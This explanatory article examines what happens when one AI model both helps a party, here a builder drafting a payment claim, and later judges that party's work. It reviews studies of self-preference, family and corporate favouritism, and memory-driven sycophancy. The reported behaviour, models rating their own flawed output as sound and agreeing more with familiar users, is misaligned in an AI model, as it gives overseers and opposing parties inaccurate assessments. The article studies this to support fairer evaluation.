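# When one AI system both assists a party and later judges that party's work

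## How an AI system comes to judge work it helped to make

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast amount of writing, that responds to text with text. People use such models as assistants to draft letters, job applications, software and legal claims. They also use them to assess the same kinds of work, such as by grading essays, ranking applicants, checking programs for faults or deciding disputes. The model is a helper in the first role and a judge in the second, and the party is the person or organisation whose work or case it judges. Because a handful of companies supply the leading models, the same model can easily both help and judge one party.

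A lawyer who had drafted a claim could hardly then rule on it. The case of an AI system is less clear, because two conversations with the same model may share a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how the product around the model works.

Suppose a property owner has not paid a builder, and the builder asks an AI assistant to draft a payment claim for 100,000 dollars. The builder also tells the assistant that he would accept 60,000 and that one of the invoices is doubtful. The assistant writes a clear, well-organised claim for the full sum. The owner disputes it, and both sides agree to let an AI system decide. That system runs on the same model that wrote the claim.

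### Why people combine the roles

There are decent reasons to use an AI system as a judge. *PublicAgent* (2025), a paper on a system for analysing public data, defends its own model judge by pointing out that human review of long documents is costly and inconsistent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that model judges can work through large sets of answers without human graders and give detailed reasons for each verdict. In a small dispute, where a human decision-maker's fees may use up much of the sum at stake, a cheap AI ruling within the hour could be the only one the parties can afford.

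An AI system may also come to judge work it helped to make because it already knows the case. The builder's conversation contains the contract, the invoices and an account of what went wrong on site, so a judge that starts from there needs no briefing. Human dispute resolution makes a similar trade-off in med-arb, where one neutral person may first mediate and then arbitrate if the talks fail. The double role is already routine in programming. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write a change to a program and then review it themselves. Applicants write résumés with the models that employers use to screen them, and the American Arbitration Association now offers an AI Arbitrator for some construction disputes.

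Cost and speed are reasons to use a machine instead of a human judge, but not to use one that took part in the drafting. A new conversation with the same model is just as quick, and it may be cheaper, because a chat product sends the whole conversation through the model again at every turn, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. Of these reasons, only knowledge of the case is a reason to stay in the old conversation, and for the builder that knowledge includes the 60,000 dollars and the doubtful invoice.

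### Weights, context and stored memory

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, software runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. The weights give the model everything it can do without looking anything up, as well as its dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as favouring one style of argument. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), weights usually stay fixed after deployment. The builder's conversation therefore does not change the model itself.

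During the conversation, the builder's remarks are part of the context, which is all the text the model has available when it answers, including earlier turns. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likens the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data used in training. The context also includes the assistant's replies, any files, and usually some instructions that the product adds without displaying them. Current flagship Claude models can take up to a million tokens (pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the product has the model write a summary, which replaces the earlier text and can omit details. Whether the remark about the invoice survives depends partly on chance, so neither side can be sure whether the model still has it.

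Many products also keep notes between conversations and insert them into later ones before the user's first message. This memory has become more automatic. When saved memories arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, in April 2024, they depended on strong cues, such as a user's instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of the feature's development, says that since April 2025 a background process has drawn on past chats without being asked. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that came from it.

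So the builder can't get a judge unaffected by the earlier conversation simply by opening a new chat. A fresh context is a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier one except what someone deliberately puts in. An ordinary new chat with memory switched on doesn't meet that definition, though a temporary chat with personalisation off comes much closer. The earlier conversation might also, over time, influence the weights of a later model, because OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts while the user's setting allows it. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts.

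### Three judging formats

To use a model as a judge, someone gives it the work and instructions for assessing it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it scores a single text. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion on a list.

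The judge could assess the builder's claim in any of these ways. It might say whether the claim or the owner's reply is more convincing, or score out of ten how well the claim supports the sum. It might also work through a list of questions, such as whether every invoice has a date, whether the contract covers the extra work, and whether the amounts add up. The list is closest to how a tribunal reaches a figure, because it lets the judge allow one invoice and refuse another.

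Comparing work in pairs can make grading more accurate, but it can also make a judge favor its own output more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports an experiment in which attorneys who compared work two pieces at a time recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely recovered it. A grader built on GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it made pairwise choices. On US exams, however, a pairwise judge that had the rubric only matched ordinary rubric grading. In tests on openly released models, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, was markedly worse in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats. They suggest that a judge can identify its own text more easily when comparing it directly with another.

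Pairwise judges are also sensitive to which text comes first. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The usual precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the results disagree. This cancels pure position effects but also hides any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

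### Four degrees of sameness

"The same AI" may mean the same conversation, the same model in a fresh context, a related model from the same developer, or another product from the same company. These cases differ in what can pass from the helper's work to the judge.

| Judge compared with helper | Text of the conversation | Stored memory | Dispositions in the weights | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
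| Same conversation | All of it, or a summary | Whatever the product has inserted | Identical | Same |
| Same model, fresh context | Only what someone puts in | None, if the context is truly fresh | Identical | Same |
| Sibling model | Only what someone puts in | Possible inside one product | Overlapping, to an unknown extent | Same |
| Same company's product | Only what someone puts in | Possible if the products share user data | Depends on the model underneath | Same |

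A brand name doesn't reliably show which row a case belongs in. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that one company may build a chatbot on another company's model. The builder's assistant and the tribunal's system could therefore carry different logos but run on identical weights, in which case they would have the same dispositions even though the commercial interest is mixed.

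A judge that stays in the conversation where it helped with the work keeps all the information from it, and being in that conversation also seems to affect its judgment, apart from any facts it contains. Khullar and colleagues found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new context. They call this self-attribution bias. A fresh context removes that cue and the builder's admissions, but the judge's weights still determine how it reads a claim.

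The influence is weaker but measurable when the judge is a sibling model. Awuni and colleagues had four families of openly released models judge each other's answers, 9,312 judgments in all, with no judge assessing its own text. Each family's answers won between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges, an effect called family bias. Llama showed the smallest effect. *Play Favorites* (2025), which estimated bias in numerical scores after controlling for quality, found none in Llama or Mistral judges but some in GPT and Claude judges. The two studies used different formats and different versions of Llama, so their results need not conflict, but it isn't safe to assume that every family behaves alike. Models from different families can also be related, because developers often train one model on the output of another, a method called distillation.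 Pombal and colleagues treat how best to measure that relatedness as an open question.

In the most distant case, two products may have only an owner in common. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unfavourable news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own maker than on others, but models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. Part of this favouritism may come from information in the context about which model is responding. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, told models in a one-line instruction which model they were, sometimes falsely, and then had them rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 tests the ratings favoured the candidate or product associated with the assigned identity,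 often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect does not extend to every task. In *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the same forecast about the future of AI whether or not a post carried an OpenAI tag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

An AI company has no stake in a building dispute itself, but it would gain one if the owner argued that the company's assistant had inflated the claim, because the AI judge would then have to rule on its own maker's product.

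### Three questions about the builder's claim

Suppose the model awards the builder more, or less, than a careful stranger would. At least three different things could have gone wrong.

The judge may find the claim more persuasive than an equally sound one by a human lawyer because it is written in the model's own style. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the builder and the facts fixed and changing only who drafted the claim.

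The judge may also favour a party because it has spent a long conversation helping them, whatever the quality of their draft. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students and then had models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without that material in the context. Adding a memory profile, a short digest of the user, raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so personal knowledge can't be the whole cause. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that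 user profiles and retrieved memories worsened sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, by 61.7% on average. Both experiments concern advice to a user with no opponent present. In a ruling, where one side loses, the bias towards the familiar party might be weaker, or it might do more harm.

Finally, the judge may use what the builder told it. The builder made both admissions in private, on the understanding that they would go no further. The builder's willingness to settle for 60,000 has no bearing on what the owner owes, so a judge that ignored it would be no less accurate. The doubt about the invoice does bear on the debt, so a judge that ignored it might award money that is not due. The owner took no part in that conversation and has had no chance to respond to either admission. Running the same case with and without the admissions in the context would test whether they affect the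 judgment.

The three faults can occur separately. A liking for the text or the builder raises the award, while the admissions lower it. The owner cannot tell from an award of 80,000 dollars whether the system read the invoices carefully or overvalued the claim and then reduced the award because of the 60,000 figure.

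## Measuring whether a model overrates its own work

Suppose a model compares payment claims it drafted with claims by other writers, and prefers its own 70% of the time. That figure alone is not evidence of bias, because the model may write better claims. If its claims are better in 70% of the comparisons, a perfect judge would also prefer them 70% of the time, and a judge that chose them only half the time would be underrating them.

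Measuring this bias requires a way to tell which text is better without relying on the judge. Researchers therefore favour tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that can be tested. For other tasks they use human ratings or a vote among other models, and the result is only as good as that reference. In all the experiments below, a model judges work that the same model produced, but in a fresh context. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the model's weights and exclude any effect of the earlier conversation.

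### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the arithmetic. The self-preference score is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer over a rival's. Accuracy is the share of cases in which its own answer really is the better one. (This is the model's accuracy as a writer. Its accuracy as a judge is a separate matter.) Bias is the difference:

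bias = self-preference score − accuracy

Suppose the judging model's own answer is better in 60 of 100 cases. The model picks its own answer in 54 of those 60 cases (90%) and in 16 of the other 40 (40%), for a total of 70. A perfect judge would pick that answer 60 times, so the bias is 10 percentage points.

Those 10 points are a net figure. The judge gave its own work 16 wins that it had not earned and denied it 6 that it had. Let *a* be the accuracy, *g* the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and *w* the rate at which it does so when the answer is worse. The self-preference score is then *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *w*, and subtracting *a* gives

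bias = (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × (1 − *g*)

In this example, the first term is unearned credit (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), and the term subtracted from it is unrecognised merit (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06).

The net figure can be zero even when the judge makes many mistakes. If the judge's own answer was better in 60 cases out of 100, and it picked that answer in 70% of those cases and in 45% of the other 40, it would pick itself 42 + 18 = 60 times. The bias would be zero, although the judge had decided 36 cases wrongly. The net figure also depends on how well the model writes. A judge that tosses a coin has no preference for its own work and picks itself 50 times in 100 on average. If its answers deserve to win only 20 times, the formula gives a bias of 30 points in its own favour, and if they deserve to win 80 times, 30 points against.

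For this reason Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on *w*, the rate at which a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. That makes sense for researchers who worry about inflated test scores. A tribunal would have reason to look at both errors, since failing to recognise good work would cost the builder money.

### Deserved and undeserved wins

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to tasks with known answers. Eleven openly released models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and short programs. Models that did better at a task also judged it better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. The strong models preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer and only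 one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 97% of the time.

When its own mathematics answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own 86% of the time as judge. That average should be read with caution because it weights all seven opponents equally, including weak ones that can rarely have been right where Qwen was wrong. Against GPT-4o, the rate was 53%. Roytburg and colleagues reran the test, scoring probabilities instead of final verdicts, and got 54%, from only 20 wrong answers.

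A more basic difficulty is that Chen and colleagues had no way to separate a model's bias toward its own work from a misunderstanding of the problem. A model that gets a problem wrong has probably misunderstood it, so as a judge it may accept a wrong answer from any source.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg and colleagues test whether self-preference explains why a judge picks its own wrong answers. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly, and record the probability that the judge picks its own answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, keep the rival's correct one, and record the probability that the judge picks the wrong answer. If the judge still picks it just as often, self-preference can't be the reason. The difference between the two probabilities is the excess that self-preference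 might explain. Where several other models also failed the question, the researchers average over them. They run every comparison with the answers in both orders, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average excess is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose the builder's claim is unsound, the owner's reply is sound, and the judge finds for the builder. The control is to give the judge equally bad claims drafted by other models. If it accepts those just as often, it is a poor judge of building claims but does not favor its own. The owner loses the money either way, but a poor judge should be replaced with a better one, while a partial judge should be replaced with one that did not write the claim.

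The researchers ran this test by repeating the procedures of four earlier studies and adding the control. They made 37,448 comparisons across 16 models and nine datasets. They report their main results in 54 rows, each for one judge on one dataset.

In many rows, the apparent self-preference disappears when compared with how often the model picks other models' worse answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, both close to chance. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers in 33.5% of cases and other models' wrong answers in 41.1%. On one news dataset, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 47% of the time and other models' inferior summaries 70% of the time.

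In other rows, the excess remains. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong mathematics answers 54% of the time and other models' 34% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the rates were 65% and 42%. Of the 54 rows, 28 keep a statistically significant excess, 21 end at zero or below, and five stay above zero but are not statistically significant.

Roytburg and colleagues also report a figure of 89.6%, but define it in two incompatible ways. In the abstract it is the share of self-preference covered by the results that remain significant, while in the introduction it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for. The results match the introduction's definition. For each row, the researchers calculate how far the judge's rate of picking its own wrong answers falls when they subtract the control. For Qwen2.5-72B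 on mathematics, the rate falls by 63%, from 54.1% to an excess of 20.0 points. A row that ends below zero counts as a fall of more than 100%. The mean fall is 89.6% over the 50 rows that do not concern news summaries, and would be 93.5% with the four summary rows included.

So the figure is an average of percentage decreases, not a share of verdicts or models. The effect is easier to interpret in percentage points. Across the same 50 rows, judges picked their own wrong answer about 39% of the time on average, just under 5 points above the control.

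A judge may appear to prefer its own work simply because its mistakes are subtler than those in the control answers, which it would have good reason to reject. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues used only control answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge. Qwen2.5-32B's excess across three sets of checkable tasks was still about 12 points, as it had been with all the controls. Control answers from the judge's own model family could instead hide some bias, if the judge also favors related models' answers, but leaving them out made little difference.

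The method is less reliable on open-ended tasks, where the "worse" answer is usually the one that lost a vote among three other models whose judgments agreed only moderately.

The researchers also measured the judges' uncertainty by the entropy of their votes, which is highest when a judge is split evenly and zero when it is certain. Judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers also tended to be unsure about other models' wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from the question rather than from who wrote the answer.

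### Yes-or-no criteria and the overestimation ratio

These comparisons ask a judge to choose between two texts, the format in which self-preference is worst. A tribunal might instead check the builder's claim against a list of criteria. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models do this for their own and each other's output. They start from the overestimation rate: of the criteria that a text actually fails, the share that the judge marks as met. A lenient judge has a high rate for everybody, so they divide:

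overestimation ratio = rate for the judge's own work ÷ average rate for unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards its own work and others' work. Two of the benchmarks have criteria a computer can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with hidden tests.

On IFEval, most ratios were just above 1, and only those for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios ranged from 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B to 20.15 for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

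The two facts are consistent because GPT-5 had few failures of its own to overlook. Its programs passed 94% of their tests, which left 337 failures, and it marked 128 of those, or 38%, as passes. Programs by unrelated models failed 17,722 tests, and GPT-5 marked 252 of those as passes. Its average rate across those models was 1.9%, so it overlooked its own failures at about 20 times that rate. Those 128 mistakes barely affect an accuracy figure that covers almost 70,000 verdicts.

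GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it overlooked so few of other models' failures. Llama 4 Scout overlooked 79% of its own failures, far more than GPT-5, but it also overlooked 68% of other models' failures, so its ratio was only 1.17. An owner worried about an unsound claim would still do better with GPT-5. But GPT-5 also has the wider gap in percentage points, 36 against 11 for Llama 4 Scout, so the effect does not come only from dividing by a small number.

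Small counts can also make the ratio unstable. On IFEval, GPT-5 failed 32 criteria and passed itself on seven of them, for a ratio of 1.47. If it had passed itself on five, the ratio would have been 1.05. The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so the result is compatible with both strong self-preference and its opposite.

To check whether GPT-5's few programming failures were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 9, 14, 15, 7 and zero, from the hardest group that contained any of its failures to the easiest. In a second check, they used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, with wide margins of error because each comparison used fewer than 250 tests. Difficulty seems to explain a good part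 of the ratio of 20, but not all of it. Some doubt remains because two programs can fail the same test for reasons that are not equally visible.

The criteria in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, call for judgment and have no ground truth, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models as a reference. They compared each judge's scores with this reference and corrected for the judge's general leniency or strictness. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. The errors for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B were within a quarter of a point of zero. Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1 points and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B by 1.1.

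The 10.9 points are probably not all self-preference, because four unrelated judges, two Llama and two Qwen models, also overrated Gemma 3 4B by three to five points each. By the logic of the control answer, only the remaining six to eight points are specific to Gemma judging its own work. However, the reference includes votes from each judge's own family, which makes self-preference look smaller. When the researchers excluded those votes, GPT-5's overestimation ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

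Judges' leniency toward their own work also varied with the kind of criterion. It was especially high in conversations about emergency referrals and, with much less certainty, in those that tested communication. There was no extra leniency on criteria about following instructions. By analogy, a judge may have more room for bias when deciding whether the builder's claim explains the delay convincingly than when checking whether every invoice has a date.

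Pombal and colleagues calculated the same ratio for family bias. On IFEval, most family ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios were 1.6 to 1.7 for the Claude models and about 12 for GPT-5. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 9.0 for GPT-5's failures and 6.0 for its own. This fits better with GPT-5's mistakes being hard to spot, the two models sharing blind spots, or both, than with GPT-oss-120B preferring its own work.

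### Scores and pairs of equal quality

Numerical scores need another method, because judges use the scale differently. *Play Favorites* handles this with regression, a technique that estimates how much each of several factors adds to an outcome. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each answer, and the same nine models then scored all the answers. The regression treats each score as a sum:

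judge's score = judge's usual leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-work bonus + family bonus

The own-work bonus is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over another model's answer that people rated equally highly. The estimate also adjusts for which quality is being rated, such as completeness. The bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which rated its own faithfulness to source texts especially harshly. The bias was typically about 0.02, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is tiny, but about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

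This approach relies heavily on the human ratings. If the raters miss a real difference in quality that the judge's scores reflect, the regression counts that difference as an own-work bonus. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance. Reassuringly, the main pattern held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from models outside the family under study.

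Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measure the bias without human ratings, using only pairs of answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten, and two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. The bias is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer from these pairs, minus a baseline from comparisons that exclude its work. Across 20 models, more capable models were not less biased, and were often more biased. Having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

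The method's weak point is its definition of "equal". The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Still, human experts agreed with how the method classified pairs as equal or unequal in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases, so it is rough but usable.

### Where the results conflict

An average excess of 5 points and a ratio of 20 look closer together when expressed in the same units. In the table, "own" is the rate at which a judge picked or passed its own failing work, and "others'" is the rate for other models' failing work.

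| Study | Judge and task | Own | Others' | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, multiple choice | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 0.6 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 1.6 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| Pombal and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, medical chat | 17.0% | 24.1% | −7.1 | 0.7 |
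| Pombal and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, programs | 79.2% | 67.8% | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Pombal and colleagues | GPT-5, medical chat | 8.3% | 5.4% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Pombal and colleagues | GPT-5, programs | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20 |

Most of these gaps are of the same order, and both studies include judges that rate their own work more harshly than others' work. But GPT-5's gap on programs is larger than any in the 54 rows of Roytburg and colleagues' main results. This could be because they did not test GPT-5 as a judge. The choice of control probably explains some of the difference. Roytburg and colleagues match each wrong answer with another wrong answer to the same question, whereas Pombal and colleagues, in their main ratio, compare GPT-5's failures with all the failures of unrelated models, including glaring ones. The ratios of 5.5 and 12.3 from shared failures are the fairer comparison, and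 they are still high.

Llama's results are mixed because the tasks differ. *Play Favorites* found that Llama 3 8B underrated itself, and the Llama 4 models did the same on medical conversations, but both Llama 4 models overlooked their own programming failures more often than other models'. GPT-5's ratio also varied by task, from 20 on programs to 1.5 on medical conversations. A single bias figure for a model is therefore of little use unless the task is reported with it.

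The studies largely agree that this bias is stronger in larger models. On multiple choice, the excess that Roytburg and colleagues measured rises steadily within the Qwen2.5 series, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 19.3 for the largest. Chen and colleagues had seen the same trend without the control, and Yang and colleagues also warn against assuming that the most capable judge is the fairest. A strong model makes fewer mistakes as a writer, so this bias has fewer chances to appear, but it tends to be stronger when the model does make a mistake. There are exceptions, such as the small Gemma model on medical conversations.

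Findings differ on whether it helps to let the judge reason in writing before it decides. Chen and colleagues found that with reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong mathematics answers 19% of the time, down from 57%. Roytburg and colleagues added the control and found no consistent benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the excess was higher with reasoning on mathematics and disappeared on multiple choice, although the sets of wrong answers were not the same. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction on IFEval when GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer. Reasoning may make a judge better at spotting errors in general without making it more even-handed between its own errors and others'.

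None of these experiments used payment claims, and newer models have replaced even the most recent judges in them. A tribunal could still use their control to test its own system. It could plant the same errors in claims drafted by its own model and by others, pair each claim with a sound reply, and count how often the judge accepted the flawed claims from each source.

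## Why a model may overrate its own work

A model can overrate its own work even when it judges in a fresh context and isn't shown the author's name. Researchers have proposed several causes. The judge may recognise the text, find its wording familiar, or share the misunderstanding that led to a mistake in it. The same training may also have shaped both how it writes and how it judges answers. The cause matters to the owner in the building dispute because removing the drafter's name from the claim might stop a judge from favouring work labelled as its own, but not from misreading the contract in the same way as the drafter.

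### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether a model prefers a text because it wrote that text. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections that include human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary of an article beside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

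The researchers then tested whether changing a model's ability to recognise its own summaries would change its preference for them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on summaries of 500 articles, supplying the right answer to the authorship question. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the preference for the model's own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one news collection had the same effect on summaries from the other. As controls, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. Those copies showed the same relationship between recognition and preference.

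Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation. The training also made the models more confident in their pairwise answers, which could have pushed both scores away from the middle. The experiment did not measure which summary was better, and it lacked a control that Roytburg and colleagues later introduced, another model's inferior answer. Some of the preference that recognition was meant to explain may therefore have been ordinary misjudgment.

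In a more direct test from the same paper, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

### Familiar wording

A judge might favour its own text without recognising it. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually choosing a likely one, so when it reads its own text back, most of the words are ones it would have expected. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model:

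perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of words, and each *p* is the probability the model gave a word based on the words before it. (Real systems count tokens instead of words.) Suppose the model gives the three words of "payment is overdue" probabilities of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8. Their product is 1/8, so the perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely words each time. If the words of "payment remains outstanding" get 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The two phrases mean much the same, but a judge that favors familiar wording would prefer "payment is overdue" because its perplexity is lower.

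Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models judging answers favour text they find more predictable. They used conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers, sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the judge finds a text), and compared the judges' choices with the human votes. Four of six openly released models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the pair included the judge's own answer. Every model also found its own answers more predictable on average than other models' answers, so Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may be a side effect of favouring predictable text.

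The researchers could not test the familiarity explanation on GPT-4, their most biased judge, because they could not obtain its perplexities. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern across model families. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, and answers from other families about 4, as in the example above. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the estimated effect of shared family shrank by 61% but remained significant. They warn against treating 61% as the share of the effect caused by familiarity. A clear answer may be both easier to predict and better, and they measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

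### Mistakes the judge cannot see

Suppose a model drafts a claim under a contract that allows interest from 30 days after each invoice, but it misreads the clause and charges interest from the invoice date. When it later judges the claim, it will probably misread the clause again. This would be a blind spot rather than favouritism, so the model would probably overlook the same mistake in anyone else's claim.

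A model's blind spots can look like self-preference, because the mistakes left in its work are mostly the ones it could not detect. For example, a model might catch every arithmetic slip but never notice a misread clause. Its own flawed claims would then contain only misread clauses, because it corrects the arithmetic as it writes. If half of other drafters' flawed claims contain a misread clause and the other half contain an arithmetic slip, the model would pass all of its own flawed claims and half of theirs. That gives an overestimation ratio of 2, even though the model treats each kind of mistake the same way no matter who made it.

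The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the programming tests of Pombal and colleagues, 65% of GPT-5's failures were in programs that the 12 judges together assessed correctly less than 70% of the time. For Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model at programming, the share was 19%. Strong models evidently make mistakes that are hard to find, but these were hard for the judges in general. With a blind spot in the strict sense, the model that made the mistake would have more trouble finding it than other judges would. The overestimation ratio also grew with the length of the judge's own programs, from 0.9 in the shortest quarter to 5.3 in the longest, presumably because long programs are harder to check.

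Blind spots may not fully explain why a model overrates its own work. If they did, a judge would accept another model's work as readily as its own when both contained the same mistake. Pombal and colleagues looked at programming tests that GPT-5 and another strong model had both failed, and found that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own work about 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's. But two programs can fail the same test because of different mistakes, so a blind spot could still explain part of that gap.

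### Style and later training

After a model's main training on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its attempts. This post-training shapes how the model writes and may give it matching standards for judging. Wataoka and colleagues describe a user who asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, then gave a list. GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the shorter reply, while GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when a model has thoroughly learned a policy about how to answer, it may use that policy to choose between answers of similar quality.

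If style matters, rewriting the answers should weaken the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured bias as the rate at which a judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which a panel of other models picks them. They had a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. With a humorous style, the bias of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9, and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 2.0 to 1.2. About 40% to 70% of the bias therefore remained. It is unclear why the rest disappeared, because rewriting a text also makes it harder to recognise and changes its perplexity.

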